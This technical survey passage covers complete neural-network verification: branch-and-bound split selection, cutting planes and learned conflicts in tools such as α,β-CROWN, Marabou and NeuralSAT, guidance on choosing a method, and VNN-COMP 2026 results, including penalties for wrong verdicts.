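| Photographs, Deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| Photographs, Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| Photographs, Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
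| Digits, large convolutional | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

A few difficult problems dominate these averages. On Deep, at least half of the problems needed no split with the new rule. On Wide, the new rule's median was slightly lower than BaBSR's (4 branches against 5), although its average was more than 50% higher. Filtered smart branching needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three. The evidence suggests that the counterexample is a better guide than BaBSR on some networks, but it does not support using the counterexample instead of testing the candidates.

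An experiment shows why the score uses the coefficients of the relaxed problem. When Li and colleagues replaced them with the gradient of the real network at the same point, the average number of branches on Deep rose from 8 to 310,939. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, so the gradient-based rule ignores it even if its relaxed output is large. In the example, this rule would miss the neuron that causes the entire error.

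### Looking further ahead

Filtered smart branching looks one split ahead. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks two splits ahead near the top of the search tree and switches to a faster rule further down. A bad choice near the top does the most harm because the verifier repeats the wasted work in every case below it.

For each candidate neuron, their method tries both phases, splits each resulting case once more, and computes bounds for the four cases. In Marabou, it tests ten candidates and counts how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises p neurons in one half and q in the other, the score is

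p·q/(p + q + 1).

A split that stabilises 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises 5 in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to close both halves. α,β-CROWN instead scores splits by how much they improve the bounds.

The trial splits can also yield facts about the whole problem. If a neuron is inactive in every trial case, it is inactive for all inputs, whichever neuron the verifier finally splits. For example, the neuron a3 = ReLU(y − 2.5) from the section on merged bounds is unstable under the root bound y ≤ 3. A trial split on z1 gives its input upper limits of −0.5 and 0.5, so a3 may still be active in one case. Splitting on z2 as well lowers every limit to −0.5 or less. The verifier can then set a3 to zero everywhere and never has to split it.

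Davis and colleagues use these facts in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. Linear bounds whose lower slopes depend on the neuron ranges can become looser when a range tightens, so an additional fact might make the bounds worse. Davis and colleagues report solving up to 57% more problems, but this is their best benchmark result and a poor guide to the typical gain.

A verifier can also learn to choose where to split. One earlier approach trains a graph neural network to imitate a slow but accurate rule. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this reduced timeouts on Deep from 39% to 4% when both versions used linear programs, but only from 36% to 33% on Base. *Learning to Split* applies reinforcement learning to the choice, for cases where the verifier must answer many queries about one network. Training takes time before the first proof, so it makes most sense when there are many similar problems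 to solve.

### Reaching the same method from enumeration

The enumeration tool nnenum came to use a similar method by adding merging. It originally split every set at every neuron that could switch. With execution-guided overapproximation, it first pushes the current set through all the remaining layers with lossy merging. If this proves the property, the tool drops the set. If not, it splits the set exactly at the next unstable ReLU in the order of execution and tries again with each part.

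On the example, this produces the same tree as before.

nnenum differs from the verifiers above in how it chooses the next neuron to split. It follows the order in which the network computes, so everything up to the current neuron is exact and only the rest is merged. Each case is therefore an exact set of inputs, with a simple linear expression for every neuron so far. A scoring rule can instead pick any neuron in any layer, which may save splits if a late neuron causes most of the error. nnenum's merged attempts save time on properties that hold by a wide margin, such as ACAS Xu property 1.

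### The reverse of symbolic execution

Symbolic execution starts with every path separate and merges paths whose differences matter little later on, while branch and bound starts with every pattern merged and separates patterns when merging them loses too much. On the example network, symbolic execution forks into four paths and could then merge the two on which the first ReLU is inactive. Branch and bound starts with one case and splits twice, which gives the same three groups.

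The starting points differ because merging has a different drawback in each setting. Symbolic execution merges exactly, but later queries become harder, and how much harder is unknown until they are solved. It therefore needs a forecast, such as query count estimation, before it merges. Branch and bound loses precision when it merges, but the loss is visible as soon as the verifier computes the bound. The root bound of 3 is too high to prove a limit of 2.5 but low enough to prove 3.5. The verifier therefore only has to predict which split will help most.

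Bad merges and bad splits both add work but don't make the answer wrong. A bad merge in symbolic execution slows every later query that involves the merged variable, and a bad split doubles the cases below it without making them easier to close.

If symbolic execution runs out of time, it has analysed some paths completely and others not at all, which is useful for finding bugs. When branch and bound is stopped early, it still has a valid bound for all inputs, though perhaps a weak one, which is more useful for a proof.

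Whether a method starts merged and then splits, or starts with separate paths and then merges them, depends more on the kind of merging than on whether it analyses a program or a network. The selective trace partitioning of Babu M and colleagues analyses ordinary programs with lossy intervals, and it starts with everything merged and keeps paths apart only where the proof needs it. This is harder in programs because loops leave the number of possible partitions with no natural limit, whereas splitting in a feed-forward network ends once every ReLU has a fixed phase.

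## Constraints that shrink the search tree

Branch and bound treats every open case as a separate problem, so it often repeats work. If a group of neurons makes the relaxation too loose, the verifier has to split those neurons separately in each case where they are still unsplit. If a combination of phases is impossible, the verifier has to refute it again wherever it occurs.

Suppose a verifier splits ten neurons in the same order on every branch, which gives a full tree with 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. If neurons 3 and 7 cannot both be active, then 2^8 = 256 of those leaves, a quarter of the total, are impossible. The verifier can rule them all out with a single bound if it splits neurons 3 and 7 first, but needs 256 bounds if it splits them last.

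A verifier can shrink the search tree by adding constraints that tighten the merged bound in every case, or by recording each impossible combination when it first finds it and skipping it afterwards.

### Joint constraints in every case

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, a verifier that uses, throughout the search, the joint constraints PRIMA computes for small groups of neurons. The constraints hold for all permitted inputs, so they stay valid after any split. MN-BaB adds each one to the bound with a multiplier, as Beta-CROWN does with split constraints, and needs no LP solver.

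In the example network, where y = a1 + a2 must not exceed 2.5, the joint constraint is a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

y ≤ y + γ·(1 + x1 − a1 − a2) = (1 − γ)·(a1 + a2) + γ·(1 + x1).

The triangles' upper lines add up to a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, which turns this into y ≤ x1 + 2 − γ if γ is at most 1. Since x1 is at most 1, the bound is 3 at γ = 0, 2.5 at γ = 0.5 and 2 at γ = 1, so γ = 0.5 is enough to prove the property without a split. In a larger network, MN-BaB tunes these multipliers by gradient steps, together with the lower slopes and the split multipliers.

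Ferrari and colleagues report certifying up to 28% more on challenging networks. Later comparisons are less favourable. On four classifiers for the CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, list these shares of verified images:

| Network | Beta-CROWN (no joint constraints) | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|
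| CNN-A-Adv | 44.0%, 5.8 s | 42.5%, 68.3 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0%, 5.6 s | 46.0%, 37.7 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 41.5%, 49.6 s | 35.0%, 140.3 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5%, 5.9 s | 49.0%, 70.9 s |

The joint constraints gave no advantage in this test. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool, and the two programs differ in more than their constraints, so it is weak evidence of how the constraints would perform inside the faster program.

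### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that removes some of a relaxed problem's solutions but none of the exact problem's. Mixed-integer solvers generate many cuts before they start to branch. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver sometimes finishes quickly, with little or no branching, on problems where fast verifiers run out of time. The solver's cuts can connect neurons in several layers, unlike the constraints on groups of neurons within one layer.

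Their method, GCP-CROWN, passes these cuts to a fast verifier:

1. An integer-programming solver receives the whole network as a mixed-integer problem. It runs on the processor with branching switched off and only looks for cuts.
2. Branch and bound starts on the graphics card at the same time, without waiting for the solver.
3. In each round, the verifier collects any new cuts and adds them to all later bounds, with a multiplier for each cut.

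The cuts may involve the 0-or-1 variables δ of the mixed-integer encoding. Ordinary bound propagation cannot handle these, because the triangle relaxation eliminates them, so GCP-CROWN extends back-substitution to include them. Without cuts, the method is the same as Beta-CROWN. The verifier works on the easiest open cases first, since these need few cuts, and leaves the hard ones until the solver has found stronger cuts.

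Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 problems for each of three networks, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Network | Without cuts: time, branches, timeouts | With cuts: time, branches, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 4.1 s, 2,581, 0% |
| Wide | 78 s, 116,913, 2% | 3.0 s, 2,095, 0% |
| Deep | 5.7 s, 41, 0% | 3.9 s, 111, 0% |

A timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so the three timeouts on Base account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average. The main benefit of the cuts was therefore solving the five problems that had timed out across Base and Wide. On Deep, the tree was already tiny and grew slightly with cuts.

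The solver is also the bottleneck. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) reports that it produced no cuts within the time limit on two sets of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. GCP-CROWN verified 119 and 134 problems on these sets, compared with 119 and 135 for the same verifier without the solver.

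### One refuted case as a clause or an inequality

The second remedy needs no outside solver. When a verifier closes a case, it has shown that no input with those phases violates the property. Such a set of phases is called a conflict. The conflict "neurons 3 and 7 cannot both be active" can take two forms:

- as a clause: neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is inactive,
- as an inequality: δ3 + δ7 ≤ 1, where δ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

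The inequality that excludes an impossible combination of neuron states adds the δ of the neurons that are active in that combination, subtracts the δ of the inactive ones, and requires the result to be at most the number of active ones minus 1. For example, if neuron 3 cannot be active while neuron 7 is inactive, the inequality is δ3 − δ7 ≤ 0.

"Cannot" refers only to inputs that violate the property. In the example network, many inputs make both neurons active. For all of them, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so none has y > 2.5.

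A verifier that stores this conflict as a clause still has to split. If it sets neuron 1 to active, the clause makes neuron 2 inactive without another split, and y = z1 ≤ 2. If it sets neuron 1 to inactive, y = a2 ≤ 2. The inequality δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 achieves more. The mixed-integer encoding contains a1 ≤ 2·δ1 and a2 ≤ 2·δ2, so

y ≤ 2·(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2,

which proves the property with no split at all. The relaxed solution that gave y = 3 had δ1 = δ2 = 0.75, and the inequality excludes it. A clause takes effect only when all but one of its neurons have a fixed phase, whereas an inequality can tighten the bound before any of them do.

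### Learning clauses

NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) introduced in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, uses clauses. It adapts DPLL(T), the standard algorithm of SMT solvers. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes its main loop:

1. Represent the phase of each neuron by a true-or-false variable.
2. Choose a phase for one neuron and use the clauses to derive any phases that follow.
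3. Check with linear programming and linear bounds whether these phases still allow a violation.
4. If they don't, analyse the conflict, add a clause and backtrack.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search from time to time, a technique that SMT solvers use to escape from bad early choices.

The analysis in step 4 matters because long conflicts prune almost nothing. In the tree of depth 10, a conflict between two neurons covers 256 leaves, and one between three neurons covers 128. A conflict that lists all ten splits covers only the leaf the verifier has just closed.

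Proof-driven clause learning shortens conflicts by looking at why a case is impossible. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes PICID, a method of this kind built into Marabou. PICID uses Farkas' lemma, which states that contradictory linear inequalities can always be combined, with non-negative weights, into an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. If every inequality from a split has zero weight, the contradiction doesn't depend on that split, and PICID can leave it out of the conflict.

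Suppose the example network has an extra neuron e whose input is x2 and whose output doesn't affect y. A verifier that splits e first, then neurons 1 and 2, reaches a case in which all three are active and finds that y > 2.5 is impossible there. The contradiction uses a1 ≤ z1, a2 ≤ z2 and x1 ≤ 1, none of which involves e, so the clause includes only neurons 1 and 2.

### Shortening inequalities until they are useful

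Zhou and colleagues use the inequality form in BICCOS, a part of α,β-CROWN. They found that the inequality for a complete path never helps in the rest of the same tree, because every other case differs from the closed one in at least one split. In the example with e, the full path gives δe + δ1 + δ2 ≤ 2. In the other half of the tree e is inactive, so δe = 0 and the inequality becomes δ1 + δ2 ≤ 2, which is always true.

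BICCOS therefore tries to drop splits from the conflict:

1. It scores each split by how much it improved the bound when the verifier introduced it.
2. It removes the splits that have a multiplier of zero and a score in the lower half.
3. It computes the bound again with the remaining splits. If the case is still impossible, the shorter list gives a stronger inequality.

In the example, this removes e and leaves δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, which immediately closes the half of the tree where e is inactive. BICCOS also merges inequalities. If one inequality rules out neuron 1 being active while neuron 2 is active, and another rules out neuron 1 being active while neuron 2 is inactive, then neuron 1 can't be active at all.

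Two changes to the search help the verifier find short conflicts. It explores the tree level by level, because cases near the root have few splits. Before the main search, it can also grow several shallow trees that start with different neurons. An inequality from one tree can be useful in another even if it hasn't been shortened. After a few rounds, the verifier keeps only the tree it has expanded most often, along with the inequalities from all the trees.

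The table compares the share of instances verified and the average number of branches. The BICCOS column shows results for its automatic setting, which adds integer-solver cuts and the extra trees where it predicts they will help.

| Benchmark | No cuts | Integer-solver cuts | BICCOS | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 3,145 | 70.5%, 5,469 | 75.5%, 2,858 | 76.5% |
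| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 63,810 | 48.5%, 28,559 | 49.0%, 9,903 | 50.0% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0%, 1,566 | 54.5%, 18,271 | 56.0%, 10,060 | 57.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 18,106 | 49.0%, 17,310 | 54.5%, 12,783 | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 1,886 | 59.5%, 1,884 | 62.5%, 1,216 | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 907 | 67.0%, 809 | 70.0%, 874 | 78.5% |

BICCOS verified the most instances in every row. It gained about three percentage points on the last two rows, which contain the very large networks, without using an integer-programming solver. On CIFAR-100, however, it remains well below the upper bound set by the attack.

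On CNN-A-Mix-4, the average number of branches rose from 1,566 to 10,060 with BICCOS, and to 26,609 with a basic version without the additions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cuts may help less on such a network. The averages cover only the problems that the search verified, so a method that verifies additional hard problems can also have a higher average. Adding the extra trees to the basic version raised the verified share from 52.0% to 52.5% on CNN-B-Adv but lowered it from 62.5% to 61.5% on CIFAR-100.

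### Reusing conflicts in related queries

Many analyses run a series of similar queries on one network, and a verifier normally starts from scratch on each. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* gives a condition for reusing conflicts from an earlier query in a later one. The later query must allow only inputs that the earlier one allowed, and must count as violations only outputs that the earlier one also counted.

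In the example network, the conflict between neurons 1 and 2 holds when the inputs lie in the square from −1 to 1 and the limit is 2.5. It also holds for a smaller square or a higher limit. For a square from −2 to 2, y = 2·x1 can reach 4 with both neurons active, so the verifier must discard the conflict.

The method keeps the inherited clauses in a SAT solver, a program that decides whether true-or-false formulas have a solution. After bounding each case, Marabou passes the phases fixed so far to the SAT solver, which either closes the case or returns further phases that follow from the clauses. The experiments covered three tasks:

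| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded per task | Effects of reuse per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe change for a digit image | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Spacecraft docking, with input splitting | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic sign's label | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

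An "effect" is a closed case or a phase derived from a clause. The first task searches for the largest safe change by trying larger and smaller values in turn, so each query inherits conflicts only from queries with larger changes. This task ran 1.35 times as fast. In the second task, Marabou halves the input set when a query times out, and both halves inherit the conflicts found before the timeout. This task ran 1.92 times as fast.

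Reusing conflicts barely changed the result of the third task. Only 70 of the 1,000 traffic signs produced reusable conflicts, and the table covers only those 70. In roughly the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, because recording conflicts takes time before it helps. The method also stores conflicts without shortening them, which may explain why about 90 conflicts had only two effects.

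### Looking for lemmas before they are needed

The methods described so far learn only from cases that the search closes. Davis and Wu instead pause the search to look for facts, a technique known in SAT solving as inprocessing. Their method tries out splits to collect lemmas, whereas lookahead branching does so mainly to choose between the splits.

Before the search starts, the verifier sets each unstable neuron first to active and then to inactive and runs a quick bounding pass for each phase. There are three kinds of result:

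- If a phase is impossible, the neuron must have the other phase everywhere.
- If a phase forces another neuron into one phase, the verifier records an implication. "Neurons 3 and 7 cannot both be active" is the same as "if neuron 3 is active, neuron 7 is inactive".
- For every other neuron, the two passes give two ranges. The smallest range that contains both is valid for all inputs and may be narrower than the original.

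The implications form a graph, and a SAT solver checks it at each case. The verifier repeats the trial passes when the search establishes new phases that hold everywhere.

The graph also shortens conflicts. Suppose the verifier finds that neurons 3 and 9 can't both be active while neuron 7 is inactive. If the graph shows that neuron 7 must be inactive whenever neuron 3 is active, the condition on neuron 7 is redundant. The conflict then only requires neurons 3 and 9 to be active, and in the full tree of depth 10 it covers 256 leaves instead of 128. If the graph can't shorten a conflict, the verifier fixes the conflict's phases one at a time, starting with the one that tightened the bounds most, and stops as soon as the bounds show a contradiction.

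Davis and Wu added this to Marabou, which already used PICID, and to α,β-CROWN, which already used BICCOS:

| Verifier and benchmark | Properties proved | Violations found | Timeouts | Share of time spent on trial passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 | 2.6% |
| Marabou, digits | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 | 19.2% |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 | under 0.1% |
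| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 8 | 0.2% |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 94 → 94 | 18 → 16 | 0.4% |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 70 → 70 | 35 → 33 | 2.0% |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 43 → 43 | 26 → 22 | 6.0% |

The gains are large in Marabou and small in α,β-CROWN, which had few problems left to solve on the first two networks. On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the verifier proved only two more properties.

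On SafeNLP, Marabou proved 24 more properties with the lemmas but found 21 fewer violations. Davis and Wu explain that lemmas can always help with a proof because it has to close every case, while a single input is enough for a violation. The lemmas change the search order and can delay the case that contains such an input. α,β-CROWN avoids this problem on these benchmarks because its initial attack finds all the violations before the search begins.

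### What the constraints cost

A constraint that makes each bound k times slower saves time only if it shrinks the tree by more than a factor of k. The cuts on Base did this easily, reducing the number of branches by a factor of 80 while raising the time per branch from about 0.6 to 1.6 milliseconds. These times are the average time divided by the average number of branches. They include preparation, and the run without cuts comes from an earlier publication, so the slowdown is only approximate.

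Each constraint also takes memory, especially if multipliers are tuned separately for each case in a batch. A batch of 400 cases with 150 inequalities, about the number BICCOS learns per problem without an integer-programming solver, needs 60,000 extra multipliers. With the roughly 5,700 inequalities that BICCOS's automatic setting collected on one benchmark, it needs 2.3 million. BICCOS uses less memory by keeping one list of inequalities for all cases instead of adapting them to each case's splits. MN-BaB saves memory by sharing multipliers within a layer, as Beta-CROWN does.

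Shortening a conflict requires computing at least one more bound, and that work is wasted if the attempt fails. Zhou and colleagues limit BICCOS to one attempt per conflict and to the first 40 rounds of the search, when a short conflict can still close many open cases. Consulting a SAT solver takes almost no time by comparison, but it rarely closes a case. On ACAS Xu, Marabou checked its implications about 729 times per problem and closed a case about 8 times.

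## Choosing how far to split and checking the answer

Finding out which method to use for a given network and property usually takes minutes. The fast steps come first because they settle many problems outright and show how hard the rest are.

### A working order

1. Run an attack from several starting points. If it finds an input that breaks the property, confirm it by running the real network, and stop.
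2. Compute the merged bound with tuned slopes. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Record three numbers: how many neurons are unstable, how far the bound is from the property, and how many inputs can vary.
4. Use these numbers to choose between input splitting, ReLU splitting, joint constraints and an exact solver.

SuperSimple, a tool in the 2026 competition, performs only the first two steps. It runs a gradient attack, then computes linear bounds, first without tuning the slopes and then with tuning, and never splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It found 85% as many violations as the winner (1,007 against 1,182) but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982), so splitting matters mainly for properties that hold.

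The distance to the property is easiest to read when the property has a standard form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* adds a final layer whose single output must stay positive. For the example network and y ≤ 2.5, that output is the margin 2.5 − y. The attack and the merged bound show that its smallest value is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the lower bound must rise by 0.5 to prove the property. Properties with several conditions also fit this form, because max-pooling units can combine their margins.

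The table matches the recorded numbers to a method. The limits are rules of thumb.

| What the numbers show | Try first | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 unstable neurons | Exact solver or enumeration | Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, most of them stable |
| Up to about 10 varying inputs | Input splitting or enumeration | On ACAS Xu, input splitting solved 98.4% of 188 problems, and nnenum solved all 180 it tried |
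| Many inputs and many unstable neurons | ReLU splitting with tuned bounds on a graphics processor | On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, ReLU splitting beat both input splitting and a mixed-integer solver |
| The same, but ReLU splitting stalls | Joint constraints or cuts | On the Base network, cuts reduced timeouts from 3% to none |

The example network has two unstable neurons and two inputs, so either of the first two rows applies, and a solver finishes after five linear programs.

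Input splitting can fail even when a network has few inputs. Agate, an early-stage competition tool, proves properties using only interval bounds and input splits. It proved 85 of the 139 properties that hold for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, and none of the 121 for a malware classifier with about 4,000. But it proved none of 59 for an aircraft-taxiing controller with four inputs. Splitting helps only if the bounds tighten quickly as the input boxes shrink, and interval bounds may be too loose for that in a deep network.

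The three numbers describe one network with one input set, so it is worth measuring them again whenever the input set changes.

### When a slower bound saves time

A tighter bounding method usually takes longer per case and closes cases earlier. In a full binary tree of depth d, the verifier has to close 2^d final cases. If a method takes c times as long per case but finishes s levels earlier, its total time is proportional to c·2^(d−s). This is less than 2^d if

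s > log2(c).

A method that takes 32 times as long per subproblem must save more than 5 levels of splitting to be faster overall, and one that takes 1,000 times as long must save about 10.

The rule assumes that every branch ends at the same depth, that computing a bound takes the same time at every level, and that the property holds, so the verifier has to close every case. Real trees are uneven, so it is better to compare the number of cases directly, as for the constraints in the previous section. The time per case should come from runs at full batch size, since handling one case at a time loses the advantage of a graphics processor.

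The rule explains two earlier results on the Base network. In measurements by Wang and colleagues, linear programs took about 5,200 times as long per branch as fast bounds with multipliers, so they needed to save more than 12 levels but saved only about 9. More of the linear-program runs timed out, so the shortfall would probably have been larger with complete trees. Cuts from an integer-programming solver needed to save only 1.5 levels and saved more than 6.

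The number of levels also determines whether a proof is feasible at all. The table shows the time for the final cases of a full tree at 10,000 cases a second:

| Depth | Final cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 s |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 s |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 30 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 years |

Including the intermediate cases roughly doubles these times. The speed is optimistic for larger networks. At the 2,000 branches a second that Wang and colleagues reached on Base, splitting to depth 20 takes almost nine minutes. A machine ten times as fast can split only about three levels deeper in the same time, so a better bound or a better choice of splits often helps more than better hardware.

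### Signs that the search will not finish

Signs of trouble usually appear in a verifier's log long before the time limit, most directly as a worst bound that stops improving. If the bound still has to fall by 3 and the last five levels lowered it by 1 in total, the search needs about 15 more levels at that rate, which could split each open case into as many as 32,768. If the improvement per level is also shrinking, the search will need even more levels.

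Another sign is a list of open cases that keeps growing. The list shrinks only if more than half of the bounds succeed, because each failure replaces one case with two. If a constant share p of them succeeds, each open case leads to an average of

1/(2p − 1)

bounds before everything below it is closed. This is 5 for p = 0.6 and 50 for p = 0.51. At p = 0.5 or less, the search would not be expected to end until it runs out of neurons to split. Success rates normally rise with depth, so a growing list is normal at first and worrying only if the rate stays flat.

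Loose ranges inside the network can cause both symptoms. Comparing each neuron's computed range with its values on a few thousand random inputs can reveal them. For the extra neuron a3 = ReLU(y − 2.5) from the section on merged bounds, no sample gives an input above −0.5, although the computed range extends to 0.5. If many neurons show such gaps, tightening the ranges of the early layers is likely to help more than further splits. The samples may miss the extremes, so a gap only suggests that a range is loose.

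After a timeout, the worst remaining bound still holds for all inputs, and the closed cases prove the original property for part of the input set. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by splitting on inputs or ReLUs to cover as much as possible of the region where the property holds, and reports that region's share of the total volume.

The requirement y ≤ 1.5 is false for the example network. Splitting at x1 = 0 gives a bound of 1.33 for the half with x1 ≤ 0, so the requirement holds for at least 50% of the square. The exact share is 55/64, or about 86%, and further splits would bring the proven share closer to it. These percentages measure volume, and real inputs may cluster in the part where the requirement fails.

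### Training a network that is easier to verify

Instead of improving the verifier, a developer can train the network to have fewer unstable neurons. Training with interval bounds does this indirectly by penalising wide output ranges, which also narrows the neurons' ranges so that fewer of them contain zero. A developer can also directly penalise each neuron whose range contains zero.

Stable neurons limit what the network can compute. If every neuron is stable on some input set, the network is affine there. In the example, adding 2 to both z1 and z2 makes both neurons active on the whole square, but y becomes 2·x1 + 4, which has no bends. An image classifier can have a different activation pattern around each photograph, so keeping its neurons stable restricts it little when the neighbourhoods are small and more when they are larger.

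The competition's organisers give figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines a loss on attacked images with a loss from interval bounds. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
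| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Networks trained for the larger change of 8/255 were much easier to decide but classified only 57% of the unchanged photographs correctly, against 84% to 85% for 2/255. The wide network for 2/255 has a lower proved share than the standard one but more than twice as many timeouts. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust even if a verifier cannot show it.

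Relusplitter runs the idea in reverse. It takes a network and a property and constructs a network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. To see how this is possible, take the inputs for which z1 lies between 0.25 and 1.25, so that a1 = z1. The expression

0.75 + ReLU(z1 − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − z1)

also equals z1, but both of its ReLUs are unstable, and the triangle relaxation allows an error of up to 0.25 for each. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in a set that mixes original and modified networks, while SuperSimple solved 52. Difficulty therefore depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself.

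### What the 2026 competition solved

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5.

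| Tool | Solved, of 3,373 | Proofs | Violations | Penalised answers | How it merges and splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | Linear bounds with tuned slopes and cuts; branch and bound; exact solver for smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets; branch and bound; exact solver |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | Zonotopes; input splits on small problems, ReLU splits on larger ones |
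| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | Merged bounds with clause learning |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | Star sets, first with loose merging, then tighter, then exact |

The two leading tools use almost every method in the previous sections and choose among them based on the problem. Unusually, Vibecheck's developers generated its code with an AI coding assistant over two months.

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. These are some of the results:

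| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 | 32 | 32 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 | 186 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 16 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 178 | 110 |
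| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 111 | 70 |

VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems, some of which let only one pixel vary. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but 77 of their problems remained unsolved. These networks contain products and softmax functions, which can't be divided into a finite number of linear pieces, so a verifier can't finish by fixing phases.

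α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 problems in the regular track. Apart from the 77 on transformers, 40 were on CIFAR-100, 28 on networks trained with three different methods for digits and photographs, 23 on TinyImageNet and 22 on the networks trained with MTL-IBP. The proposers of several of these benchmarks had removed images that a fast bound could already verify, so the unsolved shares overstate how often a verifier fails on an arbitrary image. The time limits were also short, 100 seconds per problem for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers.

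### Wrong verdicts

Competition organizers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the reported input. They have no such test for a claimed proof, so they detect a false one only if another tool finds a violation. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect result and earns 10 for a correct one.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on a single text benchmark, and nnenum had 58. The published totals combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false. Users can immediately detect a bad counterexample but not a false proof.

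Two benchmarks test for false proofs directly. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logical formulas with known answers into networks, using a construction much like the one used to prove that verification is NP-complete. The four best tools answered all 100 correctly. SoundnessBench contains violations that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and received its only penalty on this benchmark, while PyRAT found 7 and gave no wrong answers.

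On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all problems with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs could all be correct, but the competition had no way to check. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

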